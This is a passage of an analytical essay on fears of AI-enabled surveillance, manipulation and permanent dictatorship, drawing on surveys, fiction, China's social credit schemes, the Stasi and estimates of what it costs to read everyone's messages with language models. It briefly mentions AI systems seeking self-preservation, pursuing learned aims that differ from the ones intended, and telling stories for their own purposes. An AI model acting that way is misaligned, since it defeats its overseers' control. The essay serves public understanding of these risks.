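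O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI much more as a normal technology than as a potential superintelligence. That is plausible, but the 3.4% does not prove it. The question allowed only one top worry, and a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten might still worry most about losing a job next year. Another 4.0% worried most about whether humans can align and control AI. The categories also sort most answers by subject rather than severity. The sample answer under misinformation mentions fake news and videos "influencing people e.g. in how to vote", which could describe one spoiled election or the end of meaningful elections. The answers are more than two years old, and AI has become far more capable since.

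O'Donovan and colleagues also asked the researchers to choose from a list of possible negative effects on people's lives, taken from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. The top three were the same in both groups: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service and the researchers' was less contact between people, so the groups were agreeing about everyday harms rather than catastrophes. They agreed less about AI overall, with 28% of the public and 9% of the researchers thinking that its risks outweighed its benefits.

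An older survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), produced much higher figures. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and about half of them (1,345) rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, manipulation of public opinion and authoritarian control all scored highly. Authoritarian control tied with dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses.

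| Subject | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*: deserves substantial or extreme concern | O'Donovan and colleagues: named as the top worry |
|---|---|---|
| False information, such as deepfakes | 86% | 8.8% |
| Manipulation of public opinion | 79% | 1.9% |
| Rulers using AI to control their populations | 73% | No category (power concentration 3.9%, privacy 4.0%) |

Most of the gap comes from the format, as it did with the public. The AI Impacts researchers also acknowledge that a scenario might score highly because it seemed especially disastrous, likely, or both, and that their results cannot separate the two. The 73% might have thought an AI-run dictatorship would be terrible, or they might have thought it was likely because several governments are already trying to create one.

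In the AI Impacts survey, the median respondent also put a 5% chance on AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The wording doesn't make clear whether a permanent human dictatorship would count. The ruler would still have power, so strictly speaking the species would not be disempowered, but a respondent thinking about everyone else might well have included it.

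This vagueness annoyed some participants. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part and complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey raised extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was still important to know whether most AI researchers believed existential risk was a concern. Both have a point, since a single probability can show that researchers are worried without showing which outcomes worry them.

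Naming a mechanism in a survey question may raise people's estimates. Another group of respondents estimated the chance that human *inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%, higher than the median for the general question. If the two groups were alike and took the questions literally, it should not have been higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The most likely explanation is that people find a specific story easier to believe than a general one. Asking about a surveillance dystopia by name would probably raise estimates in the same way.

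The survey's earlier results are now mostly of historical interest. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* listed the new results only as "coming soon", and they do not seem to have appeared.

In a 2025 report, Pew Research Center compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of the American public. Pew asked how positive people felt about AI's effects on various parts of society, according to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary. The experts were more optimistic, though both groups wanted more regulation. People who are optimistic about AI can still think a catastrophe is possible. In the AI Impacts survey, nearly half of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

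### Two kinds of expert

Most of the experts in these surveys build or study AI in general. A specialist in medical imaging may know how a model detects tumours but never have read anything about how a dictator could use cameras to stay in power. Experts who specialise in catastrophic risk know the scenarios much better, but many of them entered the field because they were already worried. An average across both groups depends largely on how many of each replied.

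AI experts differ widely on how seriously to take catastrophic risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey in which 111 experts rated their agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so their exact average means little. But an older survey, described in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, found a gap in the same direction. Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people between 2012 and 2014. Those in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, compared with around 7% among technical researchers.

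One explanation is that general researchers have not encountered the arguments. In the survey of 111 experts, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. But people who find a line of argument silly rarely learn its vocabulary, so doubt could have caused the unfamiliarity. The term also belongs to the theory of rogue AI, so knowing it would not make anyone an authority on police states or propaganda.

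Self-selection can produce high risk estimates even among non-specialists. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that, before the event, the median audience member put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment between 40 and 60%. AI researchers gave a median of 5% to nearly the same question in 2023. The slight difference in wording and the advance of AI since then may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are presumably more worried than most.

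Specialists have answered a version of the missing question. In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey asked them to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among possible explanations. Three options involved AI systems that escaped human control: a single hostile superintelligence, many AIs that had learned to seek influence, and AIs that pursued easily measured goals instead of what people wanted. The others were war, deliberate misuse, and "other scenarios".

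The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10 and 12.5%, so the specialists as a group considered none of them clearly more likely than the others. They disagreed a great deal with one another and reported low confidence in their own answers. The three scenarios about uncontrolled AI together had a median of 50%, which leaves substantial probability for disasters that people cause.

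The survey cannot show how many specialists had surveillance or manipulation in mind. A permanent dictatorship run with AI would presumably fall under misuse, along with terrorism. Information collapse is harder to classify. AIs trained to hold people's attention, whether with true or false content, would fit the scenario about easily measured goals, but a flood of fakes from thousands of unconnected people would not fit any of the five scenarios. Respondents who expected such a flood would have had to choose "other scenarios", which had the highest median, at 20%. Some respondents described the other scenarios they had in mind, most of which had never appeared in print.

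## Where do people get these pictures of disaster?

Most of the images in these scenarios are older than modern AI. They come from twentieth-century novels, from real police states and data scandals, and from news reports that borrow from both. Showing that any one of these sources made people afraid is much harder, because researchers have rarely asked people where their fears came from. The evidence is better for a psychological cause. People tend to think others are easier to fool than they themselves are.

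### Novels and television

The Russian writer Yevgeny Zamyatin finished *We* in 1921. Its citizens have numbers instead of names and live in glass-walled flats where anyone can see them. George Orwell read the novel before writing *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), in which the "telescreen" in the home is both a television and a camera. The main character, Winston Smith, never knows whether anyone is watching, so he has to behave as if someone always is. His job is to rewrite old newspaper articles so that the ruling Party has always been right.

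Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is closer to the manipulation scenario. The state conditions children to love the lives it has chosen for them and gives adults a pleasant drug, so hardly anyone wants to rebel. Ord would call this a desired dystopia.

In all three novels, humans do the watching and persuading. Information collapse has no equally famous novel, perhaps because rulers in classic dystopias control the truth so completely that everyone knows whose version counts.

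Levinson points out in *China's New System is Less 1984 and More Black Mirror* that people still use Orwell's vocabulary, such as "thought police", to talk about tyranny. But many people who call something "Orwellian" have never read Orwell, so using his vocabulary doesn't prove that their fear came from his books.

A British survey shows how little researchers know about where people get these pictures. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people from an online panel, weighted to represent the UK population. Cave and Dihal had earlier sorted Western, English-language stories about AI into four hopes, each paired with a fear, such as the hope that AI will free people from work and the fear that it will make them obsolete. The researchers showed all eight ideas, in random order, to everyone who had heard of AI, and asked whether they had come across each idea in the media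 or in conversation, how they felt about it, and how likely it was to come true.

| AI might... | Had heard this | Thought it likely | Were concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 35% | 51% |
| make daily life easier | 53% | 48% | 13% |
| become more powerful than us | 44% | 30% | 45% |
| strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 42% | 34% |
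| please us so well that we prefer it to humans | 20% | 18% | 51% |
| let us live forever | 19% | 19% | 21% |
| become the perfect friend | 16% | 18% | 30% |
| make us more machine than human | 13% | 12% | 38% |

The four ideas that people had most often heard were also the four they thought most likely. Hearing a story may make it seem more plausible, or people may repeat stories that were already plausible. Concern did not follow the same pattern. Only 20% had heard that people might come to prefer AI to human company, but this idea worried as many people as the far more familiar idea of being replaced.

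None of the eight ideas was about surveillance or the loss of shared truth. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, and they named only films and television series, such as *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*. Nobody named *Nineteen Eighty-Four* or *Black Mirror*. Orwell may still have influenced people's ideas. The researchers didn't ask where those ideas came from, but they recommended that someone do so.

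British tabloids often illustrate articles about AI with the Terminator robot, yet people with less education and lower incomes were *less* likely than better-off respondents to have heard that AI might become more powerful than humans (39% compared with 47%). This result surprised Cave and colleagues, and it is evidence against the idea that people simply get their fears from the media.

### Police states and data scandals

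Much of the rest comes from real events. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, recruited people to inform on their colleagues, neighbours and sometimes their spouses. After reunification, victims could read their files and find out who had informed on them. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of anything. In 2018, journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The firm had boasted that it could use psychological profiles to influence voters, although nobody has shown that it changed the result of an election.

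Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, in which surveillance, fake content and data privacy scored near the top, came three months after the Cambridge Analytica story broke. The scandal may have influenced the answers, but we can't tell because nobody had asked Americans the same questions before it. Anthropic has remarked that the most common fears about AI are older than AI, which suggests that people may be attaching old worries to a new technology.

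### Harari on language and stories

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has done a lot to popularise the idea that AI could ruin a society with words. In his April 2023 essay *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, he observed that people had earlier feared machines would use physical force to kill, enslave or replace them. He thinks language is the more surprising danger.

The argument starts from the claim that large societies depend on shared stories. A banknote has value only because people agree that it does, and laws, religions and nations also depend on agreement. People create and pass on these agreements in language. Until recently only humans could write a law or a holy book, but now AI can too, so it could change what a society believes without controlling any weapons. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Harari asking readers to imagine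 the 2024 US presidential race with AI mass-producing political content, fake news and "scriptures for new cults".

Harari made a stronger version of the argument at Davos in January 2026. According to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said that AI is an agent that can learn and make decisions by itself, not just a tool. This moves the argument from misuse towards misalignment, because an agent could tell stories for its own purposes.

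The weak step in Harari's argument is from writing stories to getting people to believe them, since someone can write a scripture and attract no followers. Harari answers that AI can also form close relationships with people, and that a friend persuades us more easily than a pamphlet does. This claim about how persuasive AI is needs experiments to support it.

It is also unclear how much Harari has influenced the public. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) claim that prominent figures sway public feeling about AI, but they reviewed 81 academic papers and did not measure anyone's opinions. Harari can't have started the fear of AI propaganda, since Americans already ranked it highly in 2018.

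### China's social credit score

Many people in the West have heard that the Chinese government uses AI to give every citizen a single score. In this account, cameras and phones record everything people do, the score falls when they jaywalk or criticise the government, and those with low scores can't travel. In *China's social credit score*, Brussee collected examples from European parliamentary debates and online commentary, including "If your score drops to 950, you will be subject to re-education." In October 2018 the US vice-president, Mike Pence, described "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". In *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, Horsley replied that the system did not exist as people usually portrayed it.

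China does have something called the Social Credit System, but it is a loose collection of schemes, most of them for making companies and individuals obey the law. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* traces it to efforts to deal with problems such as counterfeit goods and bad debts. Much of the Western story is true of some part of it, or of something near it:

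- **The travel bans** come from blacklists. The largest, run by China's supreme court, has about nine million people on it who have refused to obey a court order, such as an order to pay a debt. Fortune (2019) reported that courts had blocked more than 17 million flights and 5 million high-speed train trips by the end of 2018. None of this requires a score.
- **The score calculated from personal data** resembles Sesame Credit, a voluntary scheme that an Alibaba subsidiary launched in 2015. It used people's shopping habits, and one executive suggested that someone who bought beer might be less trustworthy than someone who bought nappies. China's central bank refused to license it as an official credit scorer.
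- **The points for good behaviour** come from local experiments. Some towns deducted points for quarrelling with neighbours, but volunteers did the scoring, not AI.
- **The cameras** belong to police surveillance, which is real and largely separate.

Brussee's claim that a social credit score "simply does not exist" is right for China as a whole but wrong for at least one city. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* summarises a study of a city of a million people, which the researchers call Meritown. Under rules from 2019, every adult there started with 1,000 points, and officials added or deducted points under 389 rules. People in the lowest class faced police monitoring. Residents could lose their rating for petitioning the local government, which is legal. The scoring was also crude, since 300 hours of volunteering could cancel out abusing a family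 member. The warning about a score dropping to 950 therefore somewhat resembles Meritown's system, but only 19 of China's roughly 330 cities had local systems of this general type, and Meritown's tracked the widest range of behaviour.

In 2019 the central government then told cities that they could use points only for rewards, and most of the experiments ended in the following years. When German journalists visited Rongcheng, the best-known scoring city, in 2024, they found that nobody cared about collecting points any more. The law firm CMS found that even companies still had no unified score in April 2026, although the government had just published a plan to work towards one.

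The false story could still become more accurate. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) reports on a study by Lin Jianxing, a Chinese legal scholar, who accepts that the system is fragmented but warns that adding AI without strict safeguards could turn it into a tool for watching people's behaviour. Other projects come closer to the surveillance scenario without using a social credit score. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) reports that in August 2025 a Chinese university proposed using OpenAI's models to predict "social governance incidents" from reports on people's personalities and emotional states.

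Chenchen Zhang, a political scientist, told Motherboard that Western popular culture has long imagined Asia as futuristic, while China is also the West's authoritarian rival, so an all-seeing scoring machine fits what people already expect. This helps explain why the idea of a single score caught on. *Black Mirror*, a British television series about technology going wrong, also provided a ready-made picture. In a 2016 episode, a woman's life falls apart as her personal rating drops. Fortune compared this with China's blacklist, although the people in the episode rate one another and there is no dictator.

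Some experimental evidence suggests that descriptions like these change opinions. *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system* (Xu, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,600 people in China. Western-style descriptions of the system reduced support for it, but only among participants who had learned that it monitors social behaviour. In a MERICS survey, *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020), Chinese respondents' approval of a combined score fell from 53% to 29% after they read about its possible good and bad effects, while Germans became slightly more positive. Neither study measured how many Westerners believe the single score exists.

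### Other people's gullibility

Orson Welles's 1938 radio drama about a Martian invasion did not send millions of Americans into a panic, though for decades people believed that it had. Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, suggest that the story lasted because people readily believe that new technology is harmful and that other people are easy to fool. Psychologists call the second belief the third-person effect, the tendency to think that a message will influence others more than oneself.

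Altay and Acerbi surveyed about 600 people in Britain and the United States in February 2022. They measured how dangerous participants thought misinformation was, then tested five possible predictors of that view, including dislike of new technology and a belief that the world is dangerous. To measure the third-person effect, they asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, their own ability to spot false news, that of their friends and family, and that of people in general. In both countries, participants gave themselves an average of 5.1. They gave people in general 3.5 in Britain and 3.3 in the United States. Overall, 77% thought people in general were more vulnerable than themselves.

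The size of this gap was the strongest and most reliable predictor of worry in both countries, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.30. A low opinion of strangers mattered most, and people who doubted their own friends and family were not significantly more worried. In a second pair of surveys, with about 600 new participants, more worried people were also more willing to like and share alarming headlines about misinformation, which may help such headlines spread.

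These correlations are modest, and all five predictors together explained only about a tenth of the differences in worry. The surveys also can't show which way the influence runs, since someone who reads a lot about fake news might conclude that other people are falling for it. The participants may also have been partly right about themselves, since they were fairly well educated and some people are better than average at spotting fakes. Altay and Acerbi argue that most people are good at it too, but their evidence predates today's AI fakes.

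The third-person effect could also explain why, in the Clearer Thinking study, more people were highly concerned about AI's effects on society than about its effects on their own lives. It fits the manipulation and information-collapse scenarios best, because both depend on many people being fooled. It has less to do with surveillance, since being sceptical doesn't protect people from being recorded.

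### Well grounded, or only familiar?

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, distinguish between worrying more because of new evidence and worrying more for another reason, such as a gripping film. They are writing about superintelligence, but the distinction also applies here. The Stasi's files, unlike an episode of *Black Mirror*, are evidence of what a government will do to its own people. A fear that began with a film may still be accurate, and Agar and Vilaça accept that a film can usefully raise concern about a neglected danger.

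People also tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, so a widely reported plane crash can make flying seem more dangerous than it is. Altay and Acerbi cite research across countries that found no relationship between fear of misinformation and how common it was. But they also cite a survey in which people worried most about false information from powerful people such as politicians, who do spread a lot of it in many countries. The public may therefore be better at identifying who spreads misinformation than at estimating how common it is.

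The historical examples give good reason to think that governments and companies will misuse information when they can, but much less reason to think that the damage would be permanent. East Germany collapsed, Snowden's leaks led to new limits on the collection of phone records, and Cambridge Analytica closed within months of the scandal. These examples overrepresent failures, though, because a manipulation campaign that worked perfectly would never have become a scandal.

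A familiar picture can also make people look for the wrong thing. Brussee asks why the Chinese government would bother to score a whole population, most of it well behaved, when it already has covert tools for suppressing the dissidents it cares about. Zheng (2026), in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*, describes a police platform with a tab for looking up journalists. The platform builds a "holistic profile" of a person from sources such as facial recognition at ski resorts and train seat records.

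## Could AI surveillance make a dictatorship permanent?

AI surveillance could probably help a dictatorship last longer, but surveillance alone would not make it permanent. Surveillance helps most against protests and plots, and much less when the ruler dies, soldiers refuse to shoot, or another country invades. In the stronger arguments for permanence, AI therefore also replaces the police, the officials and eventually the ruler.

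The best-known reason for doubt is that East Germany's network of secret police and informers was still in place when the Berlin Wall fell. The secret police, the Stasi, had 91,105 full-time employees at its height, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. A study described in DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) found that it also had about 189,000 informers in 1989. In a country of 16.4 million, that was about one employee or informer for every 60 people.

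### The argument step by step

The argument starts after someone has already seized power. For the resulting dictatorship to become permanent, all of these things have to happen:

1. AI becomes cheap and capable enough to follow most of what people say, write and do.
2. The authorities use it to find opponents before they can organise, including opponents in the army and the ruling party.
3. AI and robots take over so much policing and administration that the ruler no longer depends on people who might refuse orders.
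4. The regime keeps the same aims after the ruler dies.
5. No other country defeats the regime or shows its elite a better way to live.

Surveillance provides the first two. A ruler with only those would be hard to overthrow from below, but could still lose power in other ways.

Permanence is also a very demanding standard. A dictatorship with a 1% risk of falling each year would have a 37% chance of surviving a century and about one chance in 23,000 of surviving a thousand years. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, the regime would have a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, but it would still almost certainly fall within ten thousand years. To last indefinitely, it would have to keep pushing the risk closer to zero. Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe is easier to meet, because a dystopia that eventually ends can still qualify if it leaves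 humanity unlikely to recover.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most ambitious case for the third and fourth steps in *AGI and Lock-in*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Institutions usually drift because people die and their successors want something different, but a regime could store a detailed record of its founder's aims in many places, compare the copies regularly and repair any that had become corrupted. AI systems built to pursue those aims could run the army and the economy, and consult the record whenever something new came up. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if nobody outside it was strong enough to break it.

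The weakest part of this plan is getting the AI to pursue the recorded aims. Perfect copying does not help if the AI learned slightly different aims during training. The dictator might then create a regime that was as durable as planned but served the AI's aims instead.

### How dictatorships have ended

*AGI and Lock-in* describes what technology that nobody has yet built might make possible. History is a better guide to what surveillance alone could do. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, lists war, resistance and failed succession plans as the usual causes of a totalitarian state's fall. Dictatorships have also ended because of splits within the elite and reforms that their leaders could no longer control.

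Totalitarian governments try to remake people and control nearly everything they do, while merely authoritarian ones usually settle for obedience. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether the major totalitarian states of the twentieth century had to be short-lived or were just unlucky. He concluded that they could have lasted much longer.

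Popular revolt was less of a threat to these regimes than one might think. Caplan points out that Stalin and Mao were secure while starving millions of people to death, and that after Stalin the Soviet Union kept its population afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. A regime that people already fear this much gains little from better cameras. AI could do more against a sudden revolt, in which people go out into the street and discover how many others agree with them. There may be no plot to uncover beforehand, but facial recognition lets the police identify marchers afterwards and arrest them at home. Fewer people may turn up if they know this.

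To prevent a coup, AI would have to watch the ruler's own colleagues. It is well suited to this, since a few hundred senior people are easier to follow than a whole population. But whoever runs the system could use it against the ruler. The head of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, was one of the plotters who removed Nikita Khrushchev from the Soviet leadership in 1964, and better surveillance would have given him more information to use in the plot.

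Caplan thought succession was the main weakness of totalitarian states. Khrushchev, who succeeded Stalin, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping came to power after Mao's death and gave up most of Mao's programme. Both men had risen through the party, so a regime that wanted to stay totalitarian had to find the "closet sceptics" among its own officials. Caplan thought better surveillance would do little to expose them, so he concluded that it was "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". He worried more about brain scans, genetic screening, psychiatric drugs that make people docile, and life-extension technology that could keep the same dictator in power indefinitely.

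That conclusion now needs some revision. Caplan was thinking of devices like Orwell's telescreen, which show the police what someone is doing. A language model could search everything an official had written over thirty years for signs of doubt, which is closer to the brain scan that Caplan feared. It would still miss people who kept their doubts to themselves, or who had none until they were in charge. Caplan calls Khrushchev's turn against Stalinism "perhaps unforeseeable". Khrushchev was a loyal Stalinist in the 1930s, so a model that read his letters from that time might have rated him as one.

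Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, is a similar case. His moderate reforms led to more radical change, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union no longer existed. Caplan thinks that the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, could have prevented this by considering only hardliners for the job. AI might have helped it to choose one. Gorbachev might also have learned from AI that people were angrier than he realised, and he could have responded by either stopping his reforms or speeding them up.

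Domestic surveillance protects a dictatorship least against foreign threats, and a government that watched every citizen could still lose a war. The Nazis faced no serious internal opposition once Hitler was dictator, and only military defeat removed them. East Germany's government depended on foreign support and was in trouble as soon as Moscow made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue it.

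### What it would cost to read everything

The Stasi could not read everything, even with an enormous staff. New Histories (2011), a history magazine at the University of Sheffield, gives a conservative estimate of one Stasi officer or informant for every 63 people, compared with one Gestapo agent for every 2,000 people in Nazi Germany and one KGB agent for every 5,830 in the Soviet Union. The comparison is a little unfair because the Stasi figure includes part-time informers, but full-time employees alone still made up one in every 180 people, a much higher ratio than either of the others.

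Suppose the Stasi had wanted to read everything each East German said and wrote, generously estimated at 20,000 words a day. At 240 words a minute, reading one person's daily words would take 83 minutes. A clerk reading for eight hours without a break could keep up with about six people, so East Germany would have needed nearly three million clerks, roughly 30 times the Stasi's full-time staff, and the clerks would have needed monitoring too.

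A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For one person, 20,000 words a day come to about 27,000 tokens, or 9.9 million tokens a year. In 2025, Google charged $0.10 per million tokens for text fed into Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models. At that price, the reading costs 99 cents per person per year, or about $16 million for all of East Germany and $1.4 billion for China's 1.4 billion people.

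A cheap model would miss things, so the authorities might send the most suspicious 1% of the text to a model that costs 50 times as much. This would add only 50 cents per person a year. If both prices were ten times higher, the total would be about $15 per person a year, which most governments could still afford.

These figures cover only reading. They leave out the cost of collecting the words, most of which people speak aloud in places without a microphone. They also leave out the reports the AI writes, its mistakes and the police who act on its findings. Still, reading was one of the limits on the Stasi, and AI has made it cheap enough that a government that already collects its citizens' messages can read everyone's.

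### Evidence from China

The best evidence that AI surveillance reduces unrest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest and whether it works. They combined almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020. One police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

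Police bought more facial recognition and high-resolution cameras in the three months after local unrest. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of new hires worked at desks instead of on patrol.

It was harder to tell whether the technology worked. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison of cities could make it look as if facial recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but isn't controlled by the police or the protesters. They used 18 weather measurements to identify conditions in which unrest was more likely, especially when there was already unrest elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether such weather led to fewer incidents where the police already had a lot of AI.

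Favourable weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest in places whose stock of police AI was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). When police had bought cameras along with the AI, the weather's effect fell by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, which suggests that having too much to look at, as the Stasi did, is a real problem. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference either, so the result probably isn't just a sign that well-run cities buy more technology.

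The finding is plausible but not certain. In the simplest version of the analysis, it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, though it passes when the researchers allow for differences in population. The unrest was also local, and stopping a demonstration against a town's officials is much easier than saving a government that has lost the support of its army. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability depends mainly on AI, and their data end before governments had capable language models.

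In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. Local governments with the systems spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public services. Xu's explanation is that a dictator who can't identify opponents has to keep everyone fairly content, but surveillance lets the dictator arrest a few people and spend less on everyone else. If Xu is right, better surveillance also harms people who never think of protesting, because they receive fewer public services.

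Xinjiang, in western China, is the most extreme case. Police there have used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch reverse engineered the system's mobile app and found that officers were instructed to investigate people for things like using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. At the same time, the authorities detained hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Muslims and deployed large numbers of police across the region. Xinjiang is therefore good evidence of what a government will do with such a system, but it's hard to judge from this case what the system could do without the police.

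Language models are newer, and most public information about their use in surveillance concerns plans and capabilities. The Chinese university's proposal to predict "social governance incidents", for example, is evidence that some people in China want AI to assess attitudes as well as recognise faces, but not that AI can do this accurately or that the police have used it to stop a protest.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

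A private company that sells AI to a government may object to its use for surveillance, as Anthropic did in the United States in 2026. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused two days later.

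In early March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label had almost always applied to suppliers linked to adversaries such as China. The Pentagon said Anthropic's restrictions were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

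The government used two different laws against Anthropic, which led to two lawsuits, and the courts have disagreed. In August, a federal judge in California ruled for the company in the first, as Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government in the second, by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's reasoning that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform national security work.

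On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

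None of this proves that the Pentagon was planning to spy on Americans. A democratic government can also fairly argue that elected leaders, not a software company, should decide how the army uses its tools. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) paraphrases the Pentagon's lawyers as worrying that Anthropic might "pull the plug at any time" for ideological reasons. Anthropic replied that it can't control its models once the military has installed them on classified systems.

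But a dictator can make mass surveillance legal, and a supplier that had promised to allow "any lawful use" would then have no contractual reason to object. One company's refusal is also a limited check, because the Pentagon could turn to competitors when Anthropic refused. Refusal would be a stronger check if every capable supplier refused, or if the models themselves reliably declined to help.

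### Would subjects tell the truth, and would guards obey?

Caplan explains that in a totalitarian state, pointing out a looming disaster can look like disloyalty, so officials keep quiet and leaders make terrible mistakes. AI might give leaders better information by reading what people tell each other in private instead of what they tell their boss. This would work at first, but once people knew what the system was built to detect, they would praise the president in their text messages and complain where they weren't being monitored. Local officials might also tamper with the data to make their own districts look calm.

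Accurate information does not guarantee good decisions either. Stalin had overwhelming evidence in 1941 that Hitler was about to invade, and ignored it. He could have ignored an AI's warning too. But the objection is weaker than it seems. Bad information makes a dictatorship more dangerous to live under but does not necessarily end it sooner, because regimes can survive disastrous decisions, as Stalin's did.

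False alarms are a more practical problem. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of ten million are plotting against the government, and an AI identifies 99% of the plotters while wrongly accusing only 1% of everyone else. It will flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so about 99 in every 100 suspects will be innocent. Human analysts could not investigate them all properly.

A regime could use a better model for a second check. Even if that model made the same proportion of errors, it would leave a manageable list of about 980 plotters and 1,000 innocent people, provided its errors were independent of the first model's. In practice the errors would overlap, since both models might well misclassify the same bitter joke. A ruthless government could arrest everyone on the list, but that would weaken one of people's reasons to obey. People obey partly because they expect obedience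 to keep them safe, and someone who thinks the police may come anyway has less to lose by joining a protest. False alarms therefore limit how well a regime can target its opponents, but they wouldn't necessarily stop it from terrifying everyone.

The loyalty of a government's guards matters more than how much information it has. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The Stasi knew the march was coming, and the authorities had assembled thousands of armed police and soldiers, but the security forces did not shoot. A month later, border guards in Berlin who had no clear orders opened the gates to a crowd. More information would not have changed either outcome, because the government lacked people willing to kill for it.

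AI could remove this check if it took over the work of people who might refuse. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* warns about automating decisions that officials now make at their own discretion. A clerk can lose a file on purpose, and a policeman can recognise a wanted neighbour and look the other way. Software that processes every case would leave less room for such acts of mercy. To fire on a crowd, though, a ruler would also need armed robots or soldiers who still obeyed, as well as engineers who kept the machines working and did not turn them against the ruler. There might be far fewer of these people than there were Stasi officers, which would make them easier to watch and reward, but each would be much harder to replace.

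### Rival countries

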